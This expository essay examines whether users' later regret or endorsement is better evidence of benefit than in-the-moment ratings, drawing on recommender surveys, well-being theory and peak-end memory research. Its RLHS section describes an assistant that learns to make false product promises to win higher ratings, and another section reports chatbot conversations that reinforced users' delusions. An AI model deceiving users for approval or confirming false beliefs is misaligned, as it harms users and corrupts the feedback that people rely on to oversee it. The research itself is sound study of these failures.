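# Stated Regret and Retrospective Endorsement as Evidence of What Benefited a User

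## What is measured when users are asked whether something was worth it

Stated regret and retrospective endorsement are both later verdicts, meaning judgements people give, when asked, about an episode that has ended. Regret is the painful judgement that things would have gone better if one had chosen differently. Retrospective endorsement is a statement that an interaction, habit or choice was worth it, or that one would choose it again. Later verdicts are useful to companies that run feeds, apps and chatbots, because minutes spent and buttons pressed are poor evidence that a product does anyone good. It is disputed whether a later verdict tracks a person's welfare any better than what the same person would have said at the time.

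An in-the-moment rating is a judgement or report of feeling that a person gives during an episode or as it ends. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one in daily use. In randomly chosen viewing sessions, the company puts a single question inside the video feed, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. A model trained on the answers predicts how everyone else would have replied, and videos with high predictions get a modest boost. Meta had reason to ask because, of the videos its older rules had marked as matching a viewer's interests, fewer than half (48.3%) did so by the viewer's own account.

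Other questions aim more at the user's later judgment. Meta also asks Facebook users whether a post was "worth your time", with the stated aim of making the app valuable in the long term as well as in the moment. YouTube estimates "valued watchtime" from surveys of one to five stars, explaining that it does not want viewers to regret the time they spend. After an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company accepts the forms of reliance on a chatbot that a person would endorse on reflection. That standard is hypothetical, so a company could apply it without asking users.

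### Feelings, expectations and imagined alternatives

Giving a thumbs-up requires almost no comparison, because the person only has to notice how they feel and press. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) had 21 people report on their social media sessions for a week. They distinguish pleasantness and arousal, which describe a momentary state, from regret, which compares what happened with what could have happened.

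When users are asked whether a video was good, they judge it partly against what they expected. A viewer who clicked on a promised recipe and got an advertisement gives one star because the video fell short of the promise. That viewer feels disappointment, which is easy to confuse with regret. Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007), in *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, distinguish the two with an example from the psychologist Janet Landman. When the Tooth Fairy forgets a child's tooth, the child feels disappointment and the parents feel regret. On their account, people feel regret only if they contributed to what happened and believe that another decision would have gone better. In an earlier study of dissatisfied customers, Zeelenberg and Pieters found that regret predicted switching to another provider, while disappointment predicted complaining. The more regretful customers also tended to talk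 about the experience less. If users of feeds behave the same way, the complaints a company receives come mostly from disappointed users.

A viewer who regrets an evening spent on a feed has to imagine how the evening would have gone without it, and her regret is only as reliable as that guess. Experimenters, by contrast, often study regret with gambles and show participants what the option they turned down would have paid. Inman, Dyer and Jia did this with pairs of lotteries, and people's ratings of their own decisions depended on the winnings they had missed as well as the winnings they got.

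"Worth it" is the least precise of these phrases. Some people will take it to mean better than they expected, and others better than whatever they would have done instead. Only the second sense is the opposite of regret. Regret can also be anticipated, meaning that a person expects to feel it if a choice turns out badly, or experienced, meaning that they feel it after the outcome.

People regret things they did (action regret) and things they left undone (inaction regret). When Kahneman and Tversky described two investors who had each lost $1,200, one by buying a stock and one by keeping one, most of their students thought the buyer would feel worse. But people don't always expect action to bring more regret. In a later experiment recounted by Zeelenberg and Pieters, about a football coach whose team loses a match, people expected more regret over changing the side if it had been winning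 before, but more over leaving it alone if it had been losing. The distinction matters for platforms because an app logs what people did in it, so the company can ask about a session, but it has no record of the phone call that the session replaced. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a study of 17 Android users, covered only action regret, which tends to appear sooner than inaction regret.

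### One evening, five questions

Suppose a woman opens a video feed in bed at half past ten, meaning to watch for ten minutes, and puts the phone down at midnight.

Before she starts, she can say what she intends. Guo and colleagues collected answers of this sort with a prompt that appeared when a participant opened an app, with options ranging from getting information to "no specific goal". She also knows her alarm is set for six, and she may expect to regret a late night. But she does not know what the feed will offer. It may show her something she will be glad of for years, in which case her estimate of ten minutes was a bad one and staying longer was no failure. Asking her may also change what she does. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on decades of decision and survey research to argue that asking people for their preferences partly forms those preferences. Someone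 who has just typed "ten minutes" might well leave sooner than she otherwise would.

Suppose a user is watching short videos at 11:15 p.m. and the feed asks her to rate, from one to five, how well a video matches her interests. She is the best authority on whether she is enjoying the video, but a poor one on whether the evening as a whole was worth it. Participants in the study by Ahmed and colleagues described losing track of time, which the researchers call time blindness, so she may think she has been watching for twenty minutes when it has been much longer. The sleep she loses also depends on how long she watches, not on any single video. She could sincerely rate every video a four and still have lost more in sleep than she gained from watching, and averaging her ratings would not show this.

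When the user sees the clock at midnight, she can compare the ninety minutes she spent watching videos with the ten she intended. She also knows her mood, though the last few videos may have strongly influenced it, and she can still only predict how tired she will be.

By the next morning, our viewer knows whether she is tired. Guo and colleagues waited less time. At eight in the evening, participants looked through screenshots of the day's sessions and marked on a seven-point scale how far they agreed with "I feel regret about this phone use session". The researchers did not want to interrupt people, and they reasoned that regret involves weighing one option against another, which takes reflection, so an immediate answer might be less reliable. But by morning our viewer has to remember the pleasure instead of feeling it. She also still doesn't know how the night would have gone if she had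 stopped at twenty to eleven. She might have lain awake worrying until midnight anyway, in which case the videos did not reduce her sleep.

A year later she has almost certainly forgotten the evening, so she will answer about the habit. She now knows things nobody could have known at midnight, such as whether the late nights became routine and whether she ever signed up for the evening course she had been considering. (People tend to regret what they didn't do for longer than what they did.) But she has also changed, and a year of watching may have shaped the taste by which she judges it. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their first preference was weak or uncertain.

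Suppose she answers "ten minutes," "four out of five," "fine, I suppose," "I wish I hadn't," and "no harm done." These answers don't contradict each other, because she has stated a plan, reported a feeling, and made three comparisons, each from a different standpoint. Averaging them would be a mistake because they don't all measure the same thing. Anyone who wants to know whether the evening benefited her has to decide which to believe, and that requires some idea of what benefit is.

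### What would count as benefit

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being, or what is ultimately good for a person, into three families. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes them along with the standard objections. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, the ninety minutes benefited the woman if that evening and the next day held a greater balance of pleasure over pain than they otherwise would have. Critics cite Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked without any of the events really happening. Desire theorists hold that people do well to the extent that they get what they want. But this woman wanted both to watch the next video and to be asleep by eleven, so a desire theorist has to say which wants count. These might be her wants about the shape of her life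 as a whole, or the wants she would have with full information. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Critics call this élitist, and some list theorists reply that being élitist doesn't make a theory false.

Nobody has settled which family of theories is right, so anyone who has to measure benefit now needs a proxy, something observable that goes along with benefit on most accounts of it. *The markers of wellbeing* (Taylor 2015) develops a version of this approach for governments that want to measure national well-being. It counts something as a marker if, on every mainstream theory, it is part of well-being, reliably produces it, or reliably indicates it. Health is an example, because many list theorists count it as good in itself, while hedonists and desire theorists can agree that healthy people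 tend to be happier and to get more of what they want. A later verdict might also qualify. A hedonist could read it as a report of remembered pleasure, a desire theorist as a sign of what the person wants now that she knows how things went, and a list theorist, more warily, as the opinion of someone with a good view of her own life. None of them has to think that the verdict is itself the benefit. Another theory on Taylor's list comes closest to that view, because it holds that well-being consists in a positive attitude to one's life, but a verdict on one night's videos is not an attitude to one's life.

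Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, doubts that proxies for well-being can avoid theory. Hersch criticizes, among others, Daniel Hausman's proposal that people's choices are evidence of what is good for them when they have true beliefs about the options, are competent judges of their own good, and are choosing for the sake of it. These conditions apply to later verdicts with little change. The viewer would have to be right about what she would otherwise have done with the time, judge it fairly, and answer about her own good rather than, for instance, out of embarrassment at seeming lazy. Hersch objects that several measures can each meet their conditions and still conflict, and that a policy-maker cannot then choose between them without relying on theory. A company faces this problem when it has a rating of four out of five from 11:15 at night and an "I wish I hadn't"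 from the next morning. Hersch's own compromise is to treat well-being, for policy purposes, as "endorsed veridical experiences", roughly, real experiences that the person approves of. This makes endorsement part of benefit itself, but someone still has to decide which of the viewer's two verdicts counts as her endorsement.

### False alarms and misses

As a proxy for harm, regret can produce false alarms, where a person regrets an episode that did not harm them, and misses, where a person does not regret one that did. An episode counts as harmful here if it left the person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

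| | Regretted | Not regretted |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmed** | *Regret matches harm.* A man scrolls until two, sleeps through his alarm and misses a job interview. He wishes he had stopped. | *Miss.* A student loses an hour's sleep to videos every night for a term, feels dull and blames the timetable. |
| **Not harmed** | *False alarm.* A woman spends a free, wet Sunday on cookery videos, loses nothing by it and scolds herself for idleness. | *No regret, no harm.* A tenant watches a video about dripping taps and fixes the tap. |

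Some regrets that count as false alarms are still justified. Zeelenberg and Pieters distinguish regret over an outcome from regret over how one made the decision. They borrow an example from the economist Robert Sugden, in which someone leaves a party slightly drunk, drives home safely, and regrets it the next morning. Nothing bad happened, so the case belongs in the false-alarm cell, but the regret is justified because the decision was bad. In their own studies, Zeelenberg and Pieters found that acting against one's intentions makes regret stronger, however things turn out. So a user may well regret a session that ran past the intended ten minutes, whether or not it did any harm.

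Misses, where someone was harmed but doesn't report regret, are harder to study because counting them requires evidence of harm beyond the person's own judgment. A lack of regret isn't endorsement either, since many people never think about the episode again.

A hypothetical case shows how the two errors can occur together. Suppose 20 of 100 sessions harm the viewer, and people regret 12 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80. Regret is then three times as common after a harmful session as after a harmless one (60% against 20%). Even so, 16 of the 28 regretted sessions were harmless, and 8 harmful sessions were not regretted. A company that targeted regretted sessions would be wrong more often than right, but it would still do much better than if it picked sessions at random, because 43% of regretted sessions did harm, compared with 20% of all sessions.

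There are four competing views of what people's answers to this question are worth. The first is that a later verdict is the better evidence, because by then the person knows how things turned out. The second is that the experience itself is what counts, and a later verdict is at best a fallible summary of it. The third is that regret is a tool for learning, and its strength reflects what a person could do better next time more than how much harm they suffered. The fourth is that we should look at what people do to limit themselves, such as putting a lock on the app, rather than at what they say.

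## The view that the later verdict is better informed

The main reason to prefer the later verdict of the woman who scrolled until midnight is that by morning she knows what she lost by spending the evening that way.

At 11:15 she wants the next video, which the recommendation software picked because people like her tend to keep watching. By morning she can also think about the evening without wanting anything from it. That would be a reason to trust her morning answer even if she had learned nothing overnight. But it is an equally good reason to trust the plan she made at half past ten, before she opened the app, to watch for ten minutes.

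People who favour later verdicts often add that each of us is the judge of our own life, so if a user says her evening was a waste, a company shouldn't reply that she seemed to be enjoying herself. But she was also the judge of her own life when she gave a video four out of five at 11:15 that evening. Her authority explains why the company should ask her and not an expert, but not whether it should ask during the evening or afterwards.

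### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

The best-known appeal to this kind of authority comes from *Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A nudge steers people by changing how options are presented, such as by making one the default, without taking any option away. Thaler and Sunstein wrote that nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves", rather than by whoever designs the choice.

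The economist Robert Sugden objected that this standard has two readings and that *Nudge* switches between them. On the first reading, it refers to judgements people actually make. For example, someone may admit to a self-control problem, in that they consume more than they would choose in advance, and want help with it. Sugden thinks such cases are too uncommon to justify most nudges. On the second, it refers to judgements people would make if they were free of error. Nobody can observe those, so the designer of the nudge can assume whatever judgements suit him.

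Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves*, replied by separating easy cases from hard ones. The standard is easiest to apply when people already know what they want and need help getting it, or when they need help overcoming a self-control problem. It is harder to apply when people would be content with the result of either of two nudges, or when the nudge itself shapes what they want. In one of his examples, Mary prefers a cheap health plan with limited coverage if that is her default, but prefers an expensive plan with fuller coverage if that is the default instead. For hard cases, Sunstein suggests inquiring directly into people's welfare or looking at what informed people pick when they have to choose actively.

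In his rejoinder, Sugden (2017) argued that it doesn't much matter whether people are asked for their judgements before or after the nudge, because if those judgements depend on context, no one can use them to decide which context to put people in.

The same problem arises for the woman with the feed, who judges one way at night and another way in the morning. But a defender of later verdicts can rank her two judgements by how many of the relevant facts she had, because in the morning she knows how the night went. Mary's judgements can't be ranked this way, since she knows no more about health insurance in one world than in the other. The ranking favours the woman's morning judgement only to the extent that the new facts changed her mind. If she changed it because she woke up in a bad mood, or has started to look down on people who watch short videos, her morning judgement deserves no more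 weight than the one she made at night.

### Why an early rating rewards false promises

Some of the most direct evidence that added facts improve people's ratings comes from research on training chatbots. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method goes wrong when the value of an answer depends on what the user does with it.

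They model the situation in two phases. First the user talks to the assistant, and then she acts on her own and lives with the results. How well things go for her is the sum

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is how good one step of the aftermath is by the light of her own preferences, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. If she rates the assistant at the end of the conversation, none of these steps has happened yet, so she has to predict them. Liang and colleagues call the result the foresight value: the U she should expect if the world is as she now believes it to be. The trouble is that she got many of those beliefs from the assistant. The assistant can therefore earn a higher rating in two ways, by giving advice that leads to a better outcome or by making her more optimistic about the outcome she will get.

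Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but no set on sale has it. Liang and colleagues score a purchase at −1 if the item fails the requirement and at up to 1 if it meets it, with the cheapest qualifying item scoring 1. Buying nothing scores 0. An honest assistant tells the shopper that no set qualifies, so she buys nothing and expects a score of 0. A dishonest one tells her that the cheapest set is 8K. If she is 90% sure this is true, she expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so she rates the dishonest assistant higher. She then buys the set, which isn't 8K, and her real score is −1. Training on many such ratings pushes the assistant towards false promises, even though no one intended it.

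Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating until the user has seen an outcome. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and sometimes harmful, so they simulate them:

1. The user talks to the assistant and decides what to do.
2. A world model, which in these experiments is another language model, generates what happens next. Its picture of the world does not depend on what the assistant said.
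3. The user sees this outcome and only then rates the assistant.

The rating now reflects the "hindsight value", which is the expected U if the world is as the world model describes it. The assistant's words still affect what the shopper buys, but not what she believes she got for her money. If the assistant lies about the resolution, she buys the set, learns that it isn't 8K and gives the assistant a lower rating. The world model will make mistakes, but the assistant can't exploit them by persuading the user.

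In simulations, a large language model also played the customer. An assistant trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility, scored as in the television example, fell to −0.71. Training on simulated hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes less accurately, using the small assistant model itself.

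They also prove that if a comparison of two assistants counts only the consequences up to step N, it can misjudge the difference between them by at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total reward is at most 10, and the possible error is about 3.1 after ten steps and less than 0.05 after fifty. Looking only a short way ahead can therefore be badly misleading when the harm arrives late, as it does with lost sleep that adds up over a term. The mathematics assumes the user's preferences stay fixed, so it doesn't apply to someone whose tastes have changed by the time she gives her verdict.

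### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested their assistants on 200 people in 10 shopping scenarios, with half of the participants using each assistant. Participants saw a list of items with their features hidden and received a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could ask the assistant about that feature or about the price before deciding whether to buy an item. They rated the assistant immediately after that decision. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

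| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings. In the hindsight ratings, the assistant with the higher true utility scored more than a point higher. This result strongly supports the view that the later verdict is better informed.

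However, this result supports the view more narrowly than the word "regret" suggests. Regret here meant returning the item, and the participants had not chosen the requirement themselves. A participant told to find an 8K television could decide to return her purchase just by learning that it wasn't 8K, without reflecting on her life. Participants also gave the second rating as soon as they had read the result. The study therefore tests the effect of more information but not the effect of delay, which brings other changes along with information, such as fading memories and hindsight bias (the tendency to believe, once an outcome is known, that one could have foreseen it).

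Two details of the experiment affect how far its result can be generalized. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase never found out. Liang and colleagues also found that immediate ratings of the assistant trained on hindsight correlated with true utility, and on average these ratings hardly changed once participants knew the outcome. They found no significant correlation for the other assistant. Ratings given straight after a conversation can therefore be good evidence when the assistant is honest, but here they became bad evidence once training had rewarded the assistant for raising them.

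### What Claude's users approved of

Users of a real chatbot don't get a message telling them whether its advice was sound. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude to study what such users approve of. They sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and had a language model classify them.

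The classifier rated conversations for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A conversation might distort her beliefs, for instance, by confirming that her colleagues are spying on her. It might distort her value judgements if she asks Claude whether her partner is a bad person and simply accepts the answer, or her actions if Claude writes a message to an ex-boyfriend that she sends word for word, though it doesn't express what she cares about. For each kind of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

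Sharma and colleagues then looked at the smaller group in which the distortion seemed to have taken effect. Approval fell well below average where users had acted on distorted advice or taken on a value judgement that wasn't really theirs, but it stayed above average where they had adopted false beliefs.

The fall in approval is partly a result of the method, although it also appears to fit the better-informed view, on which people like the drafted message, send it, see how the ex-boyfriend responds and change their minds. The classifier had only the text of the conversation, so it needed some sign there that a distortion had taken effect. For actions and value judgements, the signs often included a statement of regret, and someone who has just typed "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. A user who sent the message and was pleased with the result may have left no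 sign, in which case the classifier would not have put her in this group. The low approval is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how people in general feel after acting on such advice.

The users who adopted false beliefs are a more serious problem for the view. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, Sharma and colleagues describe a cluster of about fifty cases in which people came to believe in coordinated surveillance, vast property frauds and the like. Some of them ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and the consequences included financial losses, legal trouble and isolation. Most went on believing and did not express regret, so their later verdicts clearly missed the harm. False beliefs had taken hold in 0.048% of the conversations in the sample and distorted actions had occurred in 0.018%, so the harm that users mostly failed to regret was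 more than twice as common as the harm they often regretted.

These people had plenty of time and, in a sense, plenty of new information, but they had come to interpret all of it as confirming the plot. Later facts improve a verdict only if the person can recognise what they mean, and a conversation that damages someone's beliefs may also damage that ability.

Sharma and colleagues point out that both percentages are probably too low, because a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. Anthropic adds that the people who press the buttons may not be typical, and that they tend to press them after notably good or bad conversations. The data also can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

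### A trial of chatbot advice

Someone who follows a chatbot's advice and feels better three weeks later knows how things turned out, but not whether she would have felt better without the advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that supplies this comparison. In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants, split across eight versions of the chatbot, discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies and interests.

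Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received some incidental advice about their hobbies. The researchers also asked a question similar to those companies ask users: "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Among those who had discussed a problem, people who said they had followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher than people who hadn't, on a five-point scale.

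The gap was just as large in the control group (0.98 of a point, against 1.00), and overall the two groups gave the advice indistinguishable scores. A company that had no control group would conclude from the gap that its advice was doing people good. Broader questionnaires on mood and mental health also showed no difference in well-being between the groups at follow-up. Those who followed advice had improved more than those who didn't, whether the advice concerned their marriage or their hobby. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better anyway.

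So the participants may have been right that they felt better but wrong about why. Any later verdict that credits a product with a benefit can be wrong in the same way, and waiting longer doesn't fix this. The trial doesn't show that the conversations were useless, though. Every group had conversations, so a chat about hobbies might have helped as much as a chat about a divorce.

Other results from the same trial are more favorable to later measurement. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby, presumably because problems are less pleasant to talk about. This difference had gone by the follow-up, so anyone who measured only at the end of the chat would have recorded a harm that didn't last. When the chatbot had access to personal details about the user, those who followed its advice rated it somewhat higher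 weeks later. Well-being at follow-up was also a little higher than with the impersonal version, so in this comparison the two measures agreed.

In a newer trial at Google DeepMind, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Depending on the condition, the chatbot knew nothing about them, remembered their earlier conversations, or had a summary of a survey they had filled in. One aim was to test whether personalisation affects how much people regret what they disclosed. Five days may be long enough to feel uneasy about having told a chatbot something, but it is rarely long enough to find out the consequences. Akbulut and colleagues found that repeated use did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed. A verdict given on the fifth day will therefore reflect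 how used to the chatbot a person has become, as well as what she has learned about it.

### Reading the verdict from later use

*The welfare cost of imperfect consumer information* (Reimers, Riedl and Waldfogel, 2025) estimates the value of a purchase without relying on what buyers say. The study covers the 100 most popular paid games among 50,000 users of Steam, a computer game shop that records how long each customer plays each game. The average user owned about 34 of these games, had spent $508 on them and had played them for 2,166 hours.

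Most of that money bought very little play. If users had known in advance how long they would play each game, they could have had 90% of their playing time for 40% of what they spent.

People who get few hours of play for their money may not regret the purchase, since a short game can be wonderful. Reimers and colleagues therefore compared playing time with 59,139 reviews by users in the sample, of which 12.5% did not recommend the game. Users were more likely to leave a negative review if they had played a game less relative to its price, so later behavior and later verdicts agreed at least in direction. This supports the view that later verdicts carry information, although a negative review is advice to other shoppers and only indirectly a statement of regret. Reimers and colleagues also cite a survey of British consumers by Skelton and Allwood, in which 38% regretted a clothing purchase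 from the past year and milk was the least regretted category. People buy milk every week and know what they are getting, so this result fits the idea that regret is common where buyers lacked information.

The method would work badly for a video feed. It treats an hour of play as worth the same in every game and more hours as better, which may be reasonable for something people have paid for and could easily leave alone. But it would count the ninety minutes of videos that the woman watched in bed as nine times as good as the ten she had planned. Later use is evidence of benefit only where people don't have a self-control problem with the product, and some Steam customers surely have one.

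Reimers and colleagues also estimate that full information would be worth more to the average user than all the money she had spent on these games. Nearly 40% of that gain would come from skipping purchases that disappointed her, and the rest from games she never bought and would have enjoyed. *Information and the Welfare Benefits from Differentiated Products*, an earlier version of the study, reports that 88% of users would have done better by following predictions based on recorded playing time than by choosing for themselves. Few users will regret missing a game they have never heard of, so a company that asks customers only about what they bought will learn nothing about the larger part of the potential gain.

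## The view that the experience as lived is what counts

Knowing how an experience turned out is of limited use in judging it if the person misremembers how it felt. Suppose a man has amnesia so severe that he forgets every breakfast by the next day. One of his two toasters gives him a painful electric shock when he takes out the toast, but he never remembers the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. If someone asked him the next day how breakfast had gone, he would have no complaint, yet his mornings would plainly go better without that toaster.

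Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, use this case to separate two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and for this man the toasters have equal weight. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word. A researcher can record it moment by moment (instant utility) or ask for an overall judgement afterwards (remembered utility). They argue that people with normal memories also misjudge their past experiences in predictable ways.

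### Adding up the moments

If remembered utility can be wrong, there has to be something for it to be wrong about. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) explain the idea with a course of painful daily injections. If the difference between nine injections and seven is the pain of two injections, then the suffering in the whole course is a sum. Kahneman and colleagues call this sum total utility:

T = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

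Here u(t) is how the person feels at time t, with zero meaning neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and v converts those feelings to a scale on which they can be added. If the ratings are already in equal units, v is unnecessary, and T is the average rating multiplied by the experience's duration.

They prove that, given some technical conditions, this formula follows from three assumptions: adding a stretch of neutral feeling doesn't change the total, making a moment feel better never makes the total worse, and swapping one part of an episode for a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it. A critic would attack the third assumption, because a strenuous walk is a worse way to spend an afternoon if you played tennis all morning. They answer that tired legs already affect how the walk feels, so the assumption holds as long as u records feelings and not activities.

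One consequence is that order doesn't matter. A miserable year followed by a joyful one has the same total as the same two years reversed. Anyone who thinks the first sequence makes for a better life must either reject the third assumption or hold that something besides feelings counts.

Another consequence is that no moment has special authority for judging the experience, so this view is not a defence of the thumbs-up. Suppose the woman who scrolled until midnight enjoyed her hour and a half at +3, then felt slightly dull, at −0.5, for the fifteen hours she was awake the next day. If sleep counts as zero and her day would otherwise have been neutral, the evening added 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 and the next day took away 15 × 0.5 = 7.5, so she was worse off overall. The dullness was only a sixth as intense as the pleasure, but it lasted ten times as long. Her ratings at 11:15 were accurate, but they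 covered only the pleasant part.

A user may not notice the loss afterwards either, if her memory gives more weight to how intense an experience was than to how long it lasted. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that this is part of why some addicts don't regret their addiction. The same weighting would also lead some users of feeds not to regret their losses, which are often mild and long.

### More pain, better remembered

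The evidence that people neglect how long an experience lasts began with made-up ratings. Varey and Kahneman showed people series of discomfort ratings, supposedly given every five minutes by someone having an unpleasant experience, such as listening to a loud drill. People judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although the first is the second with five more minutes of discomfort added.

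A simple formula, the peak-end rule, predicts this. It estimates remembered utility from two moments, the most intense and the last:

R = (u_peak + u_end) / 2

| | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total discomfort (ratings × 5 minutes) | 75 | 95 |
| Peak-end average | 8 | 6 |
| Ordinary average | 5 | 4.75 |

The longer episode is worse by the total but better by the peak-end rule. It is also slightly better by the ordinary average, because any average ignores how long the episode lasted. Psychologists call this duration neglect, and a company that averages its users' ratings does the same thing.

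Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people would act on such a memory. In the short trial, 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds and kept it there for 30 seconds more. During those 30 seconds the experimenters secretly warmed the water to about 15°C, which still hurt but usually hurt less. Half of the students did the long trial first. The experimenters then told the students to choose which of the two trials to repeat.

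Twenty-two of the 32 participants chose the longer trial. Among the 21 whose pain had clearly eased at the end, 17 chose it. The other 11 split almost evenly, as the peak-end rule predicts. In a repeat of the experiment without the moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

This choice is hard to explain except as a mistake. The students pulled their hands out as soon as they were allowed to, so they weren't seeking pain, and most said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which was false. Six thought the long trial was the shorter one and nine noticed no difference in length, but students' beliefs about which trial was longer had little to do with which one they picked. After comparing the durations, one student muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

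This is a difficulty for anyone who trusts later verdicts more on the grounds that the person knows more by then. The students had been through both trials, and first-hand experience is normally the best information. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues raise the same difficulty about medical consent. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain whose only benefit is a less unpleasant memory, but patients who had tried both versions of a procedure would probably choose the longer one. The paper leaves open which preference a doctor should respect.

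### In the hospital and in ordinary life

The colonoscopy studies matter more than the cold-water experiments, which are far from anything people normally do. *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (Redelmeier and Kahneman, 1996) compared patients' pain during the procedure with their later judgements of it. Kahneman and colleagues report that patients rated their discomfort every 60 seconds and afterwards judged the total amount of pain. The peak-end average correlated with that judgement at 0.67, and the length of the examination at only 0.03, although some examinations were many times longer than others. The doctors made the same error. Their opinion on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic was almost unrelated to how long the patient had been in pain, so asking an expert observer wouldn't have corrected for the neglect of duration.

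These were correlations, but *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, doctors left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than the earlier part of the procedure. The patients didn't know which group they were in.

| | Usual ending | Extended ending |
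|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The gentler ending improved patients' memory of the procedure by half a point. The difference in return rates over a median of about five years could easily have been due to chance. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for whether patients had had the procedure before, why they were having it and what the doctors found.

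A distortion of half a point out of ten is modest. In the same trial, remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with peak pain (0.44) or pain at the end (0.33). Patients who had suffered more intensely mostly remembered more suffering. But their memories barely reflected the examination's length, which correlated with remembered discomfort at only 0.10, even though longer examinations were no milder and so involved more pain in total.

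Later research supports the same conclusion. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end average and later evaluations, while duration had almost no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted later evaluations about equally well. The peak and the end of an episode tend to resemble the rest of it, so a high correlation doesn't show that people ignore the rest.

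To check that, researchers have to test whether the peak and the end improve predictions of later ratings once the average is known. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,889 people who reported how happy they were several times a day for four weeks. Their average happiness accounted for 46% of the variation in how happy they later said they were in general. Adding the best moment and the last one raised this to 48%.

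So the evidence for duration neglect is stronger than the evidence that only the peak and the end matter. Duration neglect is also the more worrying of the two for a feed. Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people short film clips, including pleasant ones such as views of a coral reef, and found that overall ratings hardly depended on whether a clip lasted 45 seconds or two minutes. If the same holds for a whole evening, our viewer's verdict will hardly depend on whether she watched for ten minutes or ninety, unless she has looked at the clock. But Kahneman and colleagues point out that their experiments used short episodes that people sat through passively and that never mixed pleasure with displeasure. An evening on a feed is longer and more mixed, and the user can leave.

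As a partial remedy, they also suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average. An app already records the duration. Multiplying duration by average feeling would account for the missing time, but more time isn't always better, as with hours played on Steam, and the company would still need to know what the user would otherwise have done.

### What people want to repeat

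People can also remember an experience as better than it felt at the time, an effect called rosy recollection or the "rosy view". Terence Mitchell and his colleagues surveyed cyclists before, during and after a three-week tour of California. During the tour the cyclists complained of rain, exhaustion and dull company, but afterwards they described the trip much more warmly.

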